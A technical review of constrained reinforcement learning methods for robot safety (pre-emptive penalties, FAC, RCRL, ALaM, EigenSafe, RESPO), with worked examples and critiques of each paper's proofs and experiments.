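Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* that Lagrangian methods act only after a violation, and describe the Lagrangian penalty as zero whenever the policy meets the constraint. That description fits P3O but not a standard Lagrangian, which weights each unit of cost by λ whether or not the policy meets the constraint. The objection does apply to how λ changes, because a λ that starts at zero stays there until the agent first exceeds the limit. APPO's early penalty does not help at that stage, because it begins at a margin of λ/ρ below the limit, and that margin is also zero.

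Their answer is a penalty that grows as the policy approaches the limit. It is a logarithmic barrier, and its implied weight on cost is

1/(τ(d − J_C)), up to a maximum of τ.

The cap replaces the infinite penalty that an ordinary barrier has at the limit, so training can start from a policy that violates the limit. With τ = 10, the weight is 0.01 when the cost is 10 below the limit and 0.1 when it is 1 below. The weight reaches 10 when the cost is 0.01 below the limit and stays at 10 as the cost rises further.

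On the square-root frontier with a limit of 25, τ = 2 gives a cost of about 24.5 and τ = 10 gives about 24.9. With τ = 0.5, the cap is below λ* = 1 and the cost rises to 100. The designer must therefore still choose a τ at least as large as the unknown λ*. A larger τ also concentrates the penalty in a narrower band, which brings back the sharp change in gradient at the limit.

When the policy is near the cost limit, the method also rewards the agent for exploring actions that strongly affect the cost. This bonus can shift the solution. The gap between the optimum of the new objective and that of the original problem is at most 1/τ per constraint plus the largest possible bonus, and increasing τ shrinks only the 1/τ terms. In the later conference version, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the bonus so that it fades on both sides of the limit.

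The 2025 experiments compared the method with TRPO-Lagrangian on four robots with speed limits, using six seeds:

| Robot (limit) | TRPO-Lagrangian: return | Cost | Pre-emptive penalty: return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1,307 | 260 | 1,342 | 240 |
| Walker2d (333) | 2,786 | 296 | 3,573 | 313 |
| Ant (465) | 3,444 | 467 | 3,752 | 448 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3,303 | 515 | 3,747 | 432 |

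The pre-emptive method met every limit and earned more reward on all four robots. Its costs were also much more consistent, with a confidence interval of ±16 on HalfCheetah compared with ±294. These results are promising, but the bonus and the barrier changed together, so the table does not show how much the early penalty contributed. TRPO-Lagrangian with a slightly stricter limit would have been a useful comparison, since that is a simpler way to leave a margin.

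Yang and colleagues also claim to prove that their method accumulates fewer violations than Lagrangian methods from any starting policy, by a margin that grows without bound. This cannot be true in general, because if a Lagrangian run never exceeds the limit, its total violation is zero, and their method's total would have to be negative. The proof compares lower bounds on how much each method improves its own objective, and a higher lower bound does not imply a lower cost.

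*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) applies an exact penalty before the policy reaches the cost limit. The penalty begins when a single update would use more than a set fraction of the remaining budget. With a limit of 25, a current cost of 15 and a fraction of 0.2, the next policy can cost up to 17 without a penalty. The increase allowed without a penalty shrinks as the cost approaches the limit.

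## A separate multiplier for each state: FAC, RCRL and their successors

The methods so far put the same weight on cost in every state and limit only the average cost, so safe episodes can pay for dangerous ones. Suppose a robot starts half its episodes on an open floor, where the frontier is 10√c, and half on a crowded floor, where taking risks pays twice as much and the frontier is 20√c. For a weight λ, the best response costs 25/λ² on the open floor and 100/λ² on the crowded one. With a limit of 25, the options are:

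| Weight on cost | Cost: open / crowded | Return: open / crowded | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.58 everywhere | 10 / 40 | 31.6 / 126.5 | 79.1 |
| 2 everywhere | 6.25 / 25 | 25 / 100 | 62.5 |
| 1 on the open floor, 2 on the crowded one | 25 / 25 | 50 / 100 | 75 |

A weight of 1.58 meets the average limit exactly, but every episode on the crowded floor has a cost of 40. Raising the weight to 2 brings both floors within the limit but gives up half the available return on the open floor. The penalty needs a different weight for each floor if the policy is to use the full allowance on both without exceeding it on either.

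### Feasible actor-critic

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) limits the expected cost from each starting state. Let V(s) be the expected discounted return from state s onwards and C(s) the expected discounted cost. The policy must keep C(s) at or below the limit d in every starting state where some policy can do so.

In some states, no policy can satisfy the constraint. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so it will hit an obstacle 30 metres ahead whatever the policy does. Ma and colleagues call such states infeasible. They also trained a braking policy under an ordinary average limit, and it crashed from some states where a collision was avoidable.

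With one multiplier per state, the Lagrangian becomes

L(π, λ) = E[V(s) − λ(s)(C(s) − d)],

where the average runs over the starting states. Strictly, only feasible states should have a constraint, but nobody knows in advance which states those are, so the formula includes them all. Weighting each constraint by how often its state occurs does no harm, because it only rescales that state's multiplier.

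A robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states, so feasible actor-critic (FAC) stores the multipliers in a neural network. The network takes in a state and outputs λ(s). Its parameters ξ follow the gradient rule

ξ ← ξ + η(C(s) − d)∇λ(s),

averaged over a batch of states. If the predicted cost from a state is over the limit, the update pushes the network's output for that state up.

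FAC builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience and gives the policy a bonus for randomness. FAC updates the reward and cost critics at every gradient step, the policy at every second or fourth step, and the multiplier network at every sixth or twelfth. Ma and colleagues start training the multipliers only once the cost is close to the limit, because otherwise training oscillates. In the theory, s is a starting state, but the code draws states from the whole store of experience, so the limit also applies to states in the middle of an episode.

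### The size of λ(s) as a warning

Complementary slackness now applies to each state separately. If the best policy keeps C(s) below the limit d, λ(s) should settle at zero. If it has to reach the limit, λ(s) should settle at a finite value, normally positive. In an infeasible state, C(s) stays above d under every policy, so each update raises λ(s) and it grows without bound. For instance, if C(s) always exceeds d by at least 3, a multiplier stored separately for that state would be at least 3ηk after k updates.

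A very large λ(s) should therefore mark a state from which no policy is safe, but the designer has to choose the threshold. Ma and colleagues used the average ratio between the gradients of return and cost, since λ equals this ratio at an optimum, and arrived at a threshold of 2. In one episode, moving blocks cut off a point robot and its multiplier exceeded 2. The robot turned and waited, the blocks moved away, and the multiplier fell. The signal is only reliable late in training, because before then the multiplier also rises in feasible states where the policy is still unsafe, and these can't be distinguished from infeasible ones.

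Two navigation tasks limited unsafe actions to 10% of steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, this corresponds to C(s) ≤ 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. The last column shows how many test episodes exceeded the 10% limit.

| Task | Method | Return | Unsafe steps | Episodes over the limit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, buttons | FAC | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
| Point, buttons | TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 |
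| Point, buttons | PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 |
| Car, goal | FAC | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| Car, goal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| Car, goal | PPO-Lagrangian | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |

The results for methods with a single multiplier confirm the problem with averages. During TRPO-Lagrangian training on the button task, the distribution of predicted costs peaked at the limit of 10, and about half the sampled states were above the limit.

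FAC's advantage may not come from having many multipliers. Its policies were more cautious, with about 6% of steps unsafe, and a lower average usually means that fewer episodes exceed 10%. A single multiplier with a limit of 6% would have been the natural comparison. FAC also used SAC, while the methods it was compared with used TRPO and PPO.

Ma and colleagues claim to prove that state-wise limits give at least as much return as an average limit. This cannot hold in general, because they also prove that if every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the limit in each of them meets it on average. The average limit therefore allows all of these policies and more, so its best return is at least as high. In the example with two floors, the best return is 79.1 under the average limit and 75 under the state-wise limits.

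### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

FAC still limits an expected sum of costs, so a state can satisfy the constraint even if some violations lie ahead. A designer may want no collisions at all. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, finds the states from which a system can stay safe indefinitely. It is named after the partial differential equation that describes the solution in continuous time.

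The method needs a function h(s) that is zero or negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. The value of a state is the worst violation on the path ahead:

V_h(s) = max over all future times t of h(s_t).

If h takes the values −3, −1, 2 and −4 along a path, the values of the four states are 2, 2, 2 and −4. The first state is safe at that moment, but its positive value shows that a violation lies ahead. Working backwards along the path gives the recursion

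V_h(s) = max{h(s), V_h(s′)},

where s′ is the next state. Ordinary critics use a similar recursion, with a sum in place of the maximum.

The feasible set consists of the states where the best policy achieves V_h(s) ≤ 0. For the braking car, h is minus the distance to the obstacle and becomes positive if the car runs past it. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. From 50 metres away it can stop 10 metres short of the obstacle, so the best value is −10 and the state is feasible. From 30 metres away it overruns by 10 metres, so the best value is +10 and the state is infeasible.

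Classical solvers compute these values on a grid, which quickly becomes too large as the number of state variables grows. For a flying robot described by six numbers, a grid with 50 values for each number has about 15.6 billion points. Reinforcement learning can estimate the values from experience instead.

### RCRL

Minimising V_h alone produces the safest possible policy, which may never do anything useful. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, added the reward. Their method, RCRL, maximises the average of

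- V(s), for starting states inside the feasible set
- −V_h(s), for starting states outside it,

subject to V_h(s) ≤ 0 in every feasible starting state. The agent earns as much as it can where safety is possible, and makes the worst violation as small as it can elsewhere. The designer has no cost limit to choose, because the boundary is always zero.

The feasible set is again unknown, so RCRL trains on a substitute:

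L(π, λ) = E[V(s) − λ(s)V_h(s)], with 0 ≤ λ(s) ≤ λ_max.

In an infeasible state, V_h(s) is always positive, so λ(s) rises to its cap, λ_max. If the cap is high, the penalty outweighs the reward there and the agent only minimises the violation, as the original objective requires. Yu and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same solution as λ_max goes to infinity, provided each has a unique solution.

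Like FAC, RCRL stores λ(s) in a network and trains it by gradient ascent, but it uses V_h(s) where FAC uses C(s) − d. The convergence proof uses RCPO's three learning speeds, with the critics fastest and the multipliers slowest, and shows that the policy converges to a local optimum with probability 1.

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a deterministic environment and policy. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments use continuous states, neural networks and a limited number of steps. They trained a stochastic policy so that it would explore, and made it deterministic for evaluation on the quadrotor. They also intended to keep the three learning rates in a set order, but the critics and the policy had the same rate in the Safety Gym runs.

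The proof also needs a discounted version of the recursion,

V_h(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V_h(s′)},

and discounting can hide distant violations. Suppose h is −1 until a violation where it becomes +1 and stays there. Then k steps before the violation the value is 2γ^k − 1. With γ = 0.99, it is negative for k of 69 or more, so the critic marks a state as feasible even though a violation is certain under the current policy.

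The first experiment used a simple system with a position, a velocity and limited acceleration. The learned feasible set closely matched the one from a numerical solver. In the second, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that extended above and below the permitted range of heights. Over five runs, RCRL learned to stay within the range and followed the circle closely where the range allowed.

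Yu and colleagues also trained the quadrotor with a fixed penalty and with a single adaptive multiplier. Both earned higher returns but violated the height limits. They tried only one weight for the fixed penalty, 0.5, so we can infer little about how a tuned weight would perform. The single-multiplier method constrained the accumulated cost instead of the worst violation, so the test does not separate the effect of the new constraint from the effect of the multiplier network.

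On three Safety Gym tasks, RCRL had the fewest violations after training, with returns similar to or better than those of the other constrained methods. It violated the constraints more often early in training, because it explores the boundary of the feasible set.

### What the worst violation leaves out

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that the maximum violation along a path gives a weak training signal. If the violations are 1, 1, 5 and 1, removing the three smaller ones leaves the value of the first state at 5. The agent can also add any number of violations smaller than the worst one without changing the value.

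This matters most outside the feasible set. Suppose the current violation is 5, and one policy leaves the unsafe area at the next step while another stays there forever. V_h is 5 for both policies, so minimising it gives the agent no reason to leave. Ganai and colleagues therefore minimise the discounted sum of violations in infeasible states.

Another weakness is the restriction to deterministic settings. When transitions or actions are random, V_h no longer has a single path to describe. Requiring every possible path to be safe would often rule out most states, since even the best policy may have a small chance of a violation. RESPO, the method of Ganai and colleagues, instead estimates the chance of a violation.

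### Why multiplier networks oscillate

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that FAC oscillates and is sensitive to how the multiplier network learns. A single multiplier lags behind the policy and overshoots. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a multiplier network makes this worse.

The states share the network's parameters, so an update for one state changes λ in others. To first order, an update at state A changes λ at state B by

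η(C(A) − d)∇λ(A)·∇λ(B).

Suppose the two gradients have length 1 and a dot product of 0.8, which is plausible for neighbouring states. With η = 0.01, an excess of 10 at A raises λ(A) by 0.1 and λ(B) by 0.08. If B is 2 below its limit, its own update lowers λ(B) by 0.02. λ(B) therefore rises by 0.06 overall even though B is within its limit, and the agent becomes too cautious there.

An update at state A changes λ(A) in proportion to the squared length of ∇λ(A), so the effective learning rate differs between states and shifts during training.

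Forgetting is another cause. Once the agent learns to avoid a hazard, it collects less data from nearby states. Updates for the states it still visits can then erase the penalty around the hazard, and the agent may return to it.

### The augmented Lagrangian multiplier network

Zhang and colleagues' method, ALaM, makes two changes. The first applies the quadratic penalty of the augmented Lagrangian in each state. If F(s) is the excess cost from state s, the effective weight there is

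max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)).

The weight changes as soon as the predicted cost does, while the network takes longer to adjust. ALaM raises ρ in steps of 1%, by a rule similar to APPO's, but caps it at 5.

The second change treats the multiplier update as a regression problem. Each state's target is its effective weight, and training reduces the squared difference between the network's output and that target. In the example with A and B, if both multipliers start at 1 and ρ is set to 0.01 so that the numbers match, the targets are 1.1 for A and 0.98 for B. A first step may still raise λ(B) to 1.06, but this is above its target, so further steps towards the same targets bring it back down.

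These further steps are essential. Wherever the target is positive, the gradient of the squared difference is −2ρF(s)∇λ(s), so the first plain gradient step is gradient ascent with a different learning rate. ALaM takes five small steps per update. The published loss computes the target from the network's current output, and if the code recomputes the target at every step, all five are gradient-ascent steps. The correction at B requires the targets to stay fixed across the five steps.

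The convergence proof assumes that the policy step finds the exact minimum and that the network can fit any target exactly. The distance from the multiplier function to any optimal one then never increases:

‖λ_{k+1} − λ*‖² ≤ ‖λ_k − λ*‖² − ‖λ_{k+1} − λ_k‖².

Adding these inequalities over all updates shows that the squared changes have a finite sum, so the changes shrink to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge, in a weak sense, to an optimal function, and that any limit of the policies is globally optimal.

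The proof also assumes that the return is concave in the policy and that the cost from each state is convex in it, an assumption that reinforcement learning problems generally do not satisfy. Zhang and colleagues call the assumption necessary and explain that the usual way to avoid it, using occupancy measures, is difficult with infinitely many constraints. The proof also requires that an optimal multiplier function exist. If even one possible starting state is infeasible, no policy satisfies all the constraints and the theorem does not apply. The proof therefore does not cover problems with infeasible starting states, where a large λ(s) was supposed to serve as a warning.

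The experiments combined ALaM with SAC on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds and 4 million steps each. The limit on the discounted cost from each state was 0.1. Under Ma and colleagues' conversion, this allows about one unsafe step in a thousand, which is much stricter than the usual limit of 25 per episode.

ALaM had the best combination of return and cost when averaged over the tasks. SAC oscillated strongly with either a single gradient-ascent multiplier or FAC's multiplier network. A PID controller and a single multiplier with a quadratic penalty reduced the oscillations but often lowered return. On the button tasks, FAC's network and the PID controller produced policies that were too cautious, while the single gradient-ascent multiplier and P3O led to severe constraint violations.

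Another baseline, feasible policy iteration, comes from *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023). It maximises return inside the feasible region and minimises a measure of infeasibility outside it, so it does not have to balance reward against safety in infeasible states. It was also too cautious on the button tasks.

One strength of the comparison is that all the Lagrangian methods used SAC and together covered both a single multiplier and a multiplier network, with and without the quadratic penalty. In a further test, replacing the regression with gradient ascent while keeping the penalty increased oscillation and worsened returns and costs. This supports the regression step but doesn't show exactly why it works.

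The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because Zhang and colleagues report learning curves and normalised scores but no table of returns and costs. The normalisation scores the best method on each task as 1 and the worst as 0, so it can make small differences look large.

Maps of the learned multipliers show that as the robot's speed increased, ALaM's multipliers fell inside the obstacles, because the robot would leave them sooner, and rose around the obstacles, because it would need more room to brake. At high speed, FAC's network marked almost the whole area as dangerous.

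### EigenSafe's single multiplier

*EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) starts from a constraint on every state and action but uses a single multiplier. In the long run, the probability that a robot has stayed safe shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. EigenSafe learns this factor, along with a safety score for each state and action. The constraint requires the expected score after a step to be at least a target factor times the score before it.

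In theory this calls for a multiplier that depends on the state and the action. Jang and colleagues used a single positive number in EigenSafe and report that it grew large enough to enforce the constraint. On four simulated tasks, with four seeds each, EigenSafe balanced reward and safety better than RESPO and two other methods. They did not test a multiplier network for comparison, so the results do not show that networks are unnecessary.

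The form of the penalty may explain why one multiplier was enough. EigenSafe caps the credit for exceeding the safety requirement at 0.001, so a large multiplier punishes violations heavily but gives almost no reward for extra caution. This is close to an exact penalty applied in every state, whose weight only needs to be at least the largest λ*(s). In the two-floor example, a penalty of 2 for each unit of cost above 25 on either floor, and none below, leads the robot to choose a cost of 25 on both. It then earns the average return of 75 that previously required two multipliers.

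The ALaM experiments do not test this explanation. P3O uses an exact penalty but applies it to the average cost, so it has the same weakness as any other method that limits the average. A direct test would train SAC with a single large weight on the excess cost in each state and compare it with a multiplier network.

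## RESPO: adjusting the penalty by the chance of reaching a violation

Like EigenSafe, RESPO (Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization) learns a single multiplier λ. It adjusts the balance between reward and cost in each state according to how likely the agent is to reach a violation. Ganai and colleagues designed it for stochastic environments and policies, which the theory behind RCRL does not cover.

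Every state s has a cost h(s), which is zero if the state is safe and positive if it is a violation. V(s) and C(s) are again the expected discounted return and cost from state s. Because costs are never negative, C(s) is zero only if no possible path from s contains a violation. RESPO requires C(s) = 0 wherever that is possible, so the designer doesn't have to choose a cost limit.

### The probability of reaching a violation

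The reachability estimation function (REF) gives the probability that an agent starting in state s and following its policy will enter at least one violation. In a violation it is 1. In a safe state it is the average REF of the possible next states. If a safe state leads equally often to a state with a REF of 0.2 and to one with a REF of 0.6, its own REF is 0.4. One formula covers both cases:

REF(s) = max{violation now, E[REF(s′)]},

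where "violation now" is 1 or 0 and s′ is the next state.

RCRL's worst violation, V_h, has a similar recursion, but it no longer holds when the next state is random. Suppose the present violation is 1 and the worst violation from the next state onwards is 0 or 3 with equal probability. The worst violation on the whole path is then 1 or 3, which averages 2. The recursion gives max{1, 1.5} = 1.5 because it averages 0 and 3 before taking the maximum. The REF avoids this error because its first term is always 0 or 1. If that term is 1, the maximum is 1 whatever the next state is, and if it is 0, the maximum is just the average of the REF over the next states.

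Ganai and colleagues train a network p(s) on a discounted version:

p(s) = max{violation now, γp(s′)}.

Without the discount, a network that output 1 everywhere would also satisfy the recursion. The discount leaves only one solution, the average of γ^T, where T is the number of steps until the first violation and a path without violations counts as zero. So p depends on both how likely a violation is and how soon it comes. With γ = 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen 69 steps ahead gives p ≈ 0.5, about the same as an even chance of a violation at the next step.

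The discount makes p too low in states where a violation is already unavoidable. The car from the FAC example, travelling at 20 metres per second with an obstacle 30 metres ahead, hits it after 2 seconds even under full braking. At ten steps per second, p is 0.99^20, or about 0.82, although the collision is certain.

RESPO's objective requires the REF of the safest policy, which Ganai and colleagues define as the one with the lowest C(s). This policy may not be the one least likely to reach a violation. Suppose one policy always has a violation of size 1 and another has a violation of size 10 in a fifth of cases. Ignoring the discount, their expected costs are 1 and 2, so the first policy counts as the safest. The REF is then 1, although the second policy would usually avoid any violation.

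### Two goals in one objective

Where safety is possible, the agent should maximise its return while keeping C(s) at zero. Elsewhere it should minimise C(s). With p*(s) for the REF of the safest policy, the combined problem is to

maximise E[(1 − p*(s))V(s) − p*(s)C(s)],

averaged over starting states, subject to C(s) = 0 in every feasible starting state.

In a deterministic environment, p* is either 0 or 1, so each starting state gets one goal or the other. In a stochastic environment, p* can lie in between, and the constraint then applies "with probability 1 − p*(s)". This is hard to interpret because C(s) is already an average, so the constraint C(s) = 0 either holds or doesn't. If p*(s) is positive, even the safest policy sometimes reaches a violation, so no policy can achieve C(s) = 0 from s.

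Minimising C(s) instead of the worst violation can make the agent leave an unsafe area, but only if the discount factor γ is high enough. Suppose staying incurs a cost of 1 per step forever, while leaving incurs 5 per step for ten steps and nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.9, C(s) is 10 for staying and about 33 for leaving, so the agent stays. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 for staying and about 48 for leaving, so the agent leaves. Ganai and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, some γ close enough to 1 always makes the agent return to the feasible set when it can.

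The RESPO paper demonstrates this on an object that moves along a line with limited acceleration and has to keep its position and velocity between −5 and 5. From states that were safe at that moment but made a later violation unavoidable, RESPO's policy steered back into the feasible set and RCRL's did not. The cost in this test was 1 for every violation, whatever its size. This made RCRL's objective nearly flat outside the feasible set, so the test does not show how RCRL would do with a cost that grows with the violation.

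### What p does to the weight on cost

The Lagrangian uses the learned p and a single λ:

L(π, λ) = E[(1 − p(s))(V(s) − λC(s)) − p(s)C(s)].

In the policy update, reward therefore has a weight of 1 − p and cost has a weight of λ(1 − p) + p. Dividing the second by the first gives the effective multiplier:

λ + p/(1 − p).

With λ = 5, the weights are as follows:

| p | Weight on reward | Weight on cost | Effective multiplier |
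|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 104 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | reward ignored |

The added term, p/(1 − p), is the odds of a violation. It stays small over most of the range and grows steeply only as p approaches 1. For the doomed car with p = 0.82, the effective multiplier is about 9.5, so the policy still gives some weight to reward even though braking is the only sensible action.

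The right λ grows with the scale of the rewards, but the odds do not. The REF therefore makes less difference as λ gets larger, except in states where a violation is almost certain. The odds double the effective multiplier when p reaches 0.83 if λ = 5, but only when p reaches 0.98 if λ = 50.

The table also shows that the absolute weight on cost falls from 5 to 1 as danger increases. All states share one policy network, so for the same estimated cost, a state where a violation is certain influences the network's parameters a fifth as much as a safe state does, or a hundredth as much with λ = 100. Cost estimates are usually higher in dangerous states, which partly offsets this.

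The algorithm also does not match the objective. The objective weights a whole episode by p at the starting state, but the policy update weights each action by p at the state where the agent took it. The update's weighting seems more useful, because it lets the agent switch from earning reward to limiting damage mid-episode. But the update is not, in general, the gradient of the objective.

The odds term works somewhat like the proportional term in constraint-controlled PPO. It reflects the risk of recent policies and falls again when the policy becomes safer, while λ accumulates past violations. The odds term can also overshoot. For example, if an agent chooses between policy A (return 10, cost 40, always a violation) and policy B (return 2, cost 0), B is better once the effective multiplier exceeds 0.2. With λ = 0.1, the agent starts with A, and p rises. When p passes 0.09, the odds pass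 0.1 and the agent switches to B. The violations stop, p falls, and the agent returns to A. The cycle continues until λ itself exceeds 0.2.

### Five updates at four speeds

RESPO repeats these steps on the experience that the current policy collects:

1. Move the reward critic's prediction, Q, towards the reward plus γ times the next prediction.
2. Do the same for the cost critic, Q_C.
3. Change the policy so that actions with a high (1 − p)Q − [λ(1 − p) + p]Q_C become more likely.
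4. Move p(s) towards max{violation now, γp(s′)}.
5. Raise λ in proportion to (1 − p)Q_C, and keep it between 0 and a maximum, λ_max.

The two critics learn fastest, followed by the policy, the REF and finally the multiplier. The learning rates must meet the same conditions as in RCPO, with one more level, so the ratio of each rate to the next faster one has to shrink to zero.

The REF has to change more slowly than the policy because it should describe the safest policy, which does not exist yet when training starts. Ganai and colleagues explain how its errors should correct themselves. If p is wrongly high in a state that could be safe, training there mainly teaches the policy to avoid cost. The policy succeeds, so violations stop and p falls. If p is wrongly low in a state that cannot be safe, the agent runs into violations and p rises. This works only if λ is already large enough to keep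 the agent safe wherever p is low. Otherwise p also rises in states where a more careful policy could avoid violations.

Their experiments start with learning rates of 0.001 for the critics, 0.0003 for the policy, 0.0001 for the REF and 0.00005 for λ. These are in the right order, unlike the rates in the RCPO experiments. But all four fall linearly to zero together, so each stays between 2 and about 3.3 times the next, whereas the theorem requires these ratios to grow. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests RESPO on tasks with a goal to reach, gives the critics and the policy the same rate.

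### A multiplier that can only rise

An ordinary multiplier falls only while the cost is below the limit, and no cost can be below a limit of zero. The increase in step 5 is a product of a cost and a probability, neither of which can be negative, so λ rises after every violation and never comes back down. (Errors in the cost critic could produce a small fall, if its output dips below zero.)

The published pseudocode instead subtracts the gradient, although λ should increase with the cost under the objective. With a minus sign, any violation would push λ towards zero, leaving only the chance of a violation as a penalty. The proof in the appendix adds the gradient, but a later equation in the same proof subtracts it. Ganai's (2024) master's thesis, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Estimation in Reinforcement Learning*, reprints the work with both versions. The experiments fit the plus sign, since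 Ganai and colleagues report that λ grew very large when the REF learned too slowly, which subtraction could not have caused.

One-way growth can let the agent settle on a single policy, as in the two-policy example. Under a limit of 20, λ swung around 0.2 forever and the agent kept switching between A and B. Under a limit of zero, ignoring the REF, λ rises while the agent uses A, passes 0.2, and stops rising once the agent switches to B, which has no cost. The last policy is then the right one, so no averaging is needed.

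Overshooting λ* does no harm in this example either. When the limit is zero, the plain penalty λC equals the exact penalty λ max(0, C − 0), so any λ above λ* gives the same best policy, as long as λ* is finite and some policy can reach zero cost.

Both conditions can fail. The frontier 10√c is infinitely steep at zero cost, so no finite λ brings the cost to zero. The best response to λ has a cost of 25/λ², which is always positive, so λ keeps rising. With a learning rate of 0.01, and again without the REF, λ reaches about 9 after 1,000 updates, where the cost is 0.3 and the return 5.5. After a million updates, λ is about 91, the cost 0.003 and the return 0.55. The agent gives up nearly all its reward to remove the last small violations. In a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, the frontier consists of straight segments, so its slope at zero is finite. In continuous problems, the slope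 is not guaranteed to be finite.

Randomness causes the same problem. If a sensor fault or a gust of wind gives even the safest policy a small chance of a violation, C(s) stays above zero and λ keeps growing. Exploration adds to the problem because the policy has to try random actions while it learns. Every violation by the untrained agent also permanently raises λ, so two runs with equally safe final policies can end with very different multipliers.

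The factor 1 − p slows the growth of λ because violations that the agent is least able to avoid contribute little. Suppose the expected cost is 10 near a hazard, where p = 0.9, and 1 on the open floor, where p = 0.3. The hazard then contributes 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the term that raises λ, and the floor contributes 1 × 0.7 = 0.7. Without this factor, the total would be 11 instead of 1.7.

This effect may be weaker in practice. Ganai and colleagues list Adam as their optimiser, and Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. If they also used Adam for λ, a gradient that always had the same sign would produce steps close to the learning rate, however small the violations were. Multiplying that gradient by a steady 0.15 would then make almost no difference, so the main benefit of the REF would have to come from the policy update.

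The cap λ_max gives little practical protection. To guarantee that reducing cost always takes priority over reward, Ganai and colleagues require it to exceed

R_max/((1 − γ)γ^T H_Δ P_min).

R_max is the largest reward per step, T now stands for the episode length, H_Δ is the smallest difference between two costs, and P_min is the smallest non-zero probability of reaching a state. If R_max and H_Δ are 1, γ is 0.99, episodes last 1,000 steps and P_min is 0.001, the cap has to be above 2.3 billion. The reward would already have no noticeable influence on the policy if λ were a small fraction of that. In the experiments, the shrinking learning rate probably did more than the cap to stop λ from growing.

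### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Ganai and colleagues prove that the policy converges with probability 1 to a local optimum of RESPO's problem. The theorem covers finitely many states and actions, episodes of limited length, and networks that can represent the critics and the REF exactly.

One assumption, called "strict feasibility", requires a policy with C(s) ≤ 0 in every feasible starting state. Since C(s) cannot be negative, this means C(s) = 0, which is ordinary feasibility. No policy can get below a limit of zero, so Slater's condition can never hold there. The zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues therefore does not apply, and neither does the usual bound on λ*, which divides a difference in return by the margin below the limit.

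RCPO's proof also needed every local minimum of the cost to satisfy the constraint. RESPO's proof needs the same assumption for the same reason, but doesn't make it. Without it, the policy can get stuck at a local minimum with a positive cost, where λ climbs to its cap and stays there. The policy is then at a stationary point of the capped problem but still violates the constraint.

The argument for the REF has another gap. Ganai and colleagues show that p converges for a given policy, because each update multiplies the error by at most γ. But the policy depends on p, so the REF that p estimates changes as p does. In the cycle between A and B at λ = 0.1, every update brings p closer to the REF of the current policy, yet p never converges. The last step of the proof treats the REF as if it were chosen to minimise the training objective, but its update only makes it a better predictor.

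Even if p settles, it describes the agent's learned policy, which approaches the safest policy only as λ goes to infinity. Ganai and colleagues acknowledge this when they explain how to choose λ_max. The theorem is best read as a reason for the order of the learning speeds, which they also tested.

### The experiments of 2023

Ganai and colleagues trained RESPO on six simulated tasks, with five seeds and 9 million steps each. They compared it with PPO-Lagrangian, RCRL and FAC, and with P3O, CRPO and PCPO, which have no learned multiplier. CRPO alternates between improving reward and reducing cost, and PCPO corrects each policy step to meet the cost limit. A seventh method used a control barrier function, which restricts how fast the agent may approach an unsafe area. The cost limit was zero for FAC and positive for PPO-Lagrangian and the methods without a multiplier.

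| Task | What causes cost | RESPO | A notable rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, goal | hazards, fragile objects | highest return of the constrained methods, some cost | PPO-Lagrangian: lower return, cost at its limit |
| Point, buttons | moving objects, hazards, wrong buttons | high return, among the lowest costs | RCRL: slightly higher return, over three times the violations |
| Ball, running | speeding, leaving the track | high return, almost no cost | RCRL: high return, high cost |
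| Drone, circle | leaving a safe zone | high return, almost no cost | PPO-Lagrangian: highest return, several times the violations |
| HalfCheetah | moving too far backwards | highest return of the constrained methods, no cost | PPO-Lagrangian: cost well below its limit |
| Reacher | entering an unsafe region | fairly high return, second-lowest cost | RCRL: high return, very high cost |

HalfCheetah had an unusual reward that counted distance in either direction. Running backwards is easier for this robot to learn, and PPO without a constraint did so, while RESPO learned to run forwards.

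The results suggest that RESPO reaches good combinations of return and cost, but they do not show that it beats PPO-Lagrangian at the same cost. A method with a positive cost limit will normally incur costs close to that limit, as PPO-Lagrangian did on most tasks. On the drone task, PPO-Lagrangian had a higher return than RESPO but more violations, so the two methods may be at different points on the same frontier between return and cost. Setting PPO-Lagrangian's limit to RESPO's final cost would have allowed a more direct comparison. Ganai and colleagues report learning curves without a table of final values, so the differences are hard to measure.

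On four of the tasks, PPO-Lagrangian was also run with a limit of zero. It had few violations, but its return was close to zero because λ quickly became too large. This comparison is a fair test of the REF, since RESPO with p = 0 everywhere is PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of zero. However, it does not separate the REF's two effects, which are slowing the growth of λ and changing the weights from state to state. A run of PPO-Lagrangian with λ capped at RESPO's final value would have helped to separate them, as would a run with a fixed weight.

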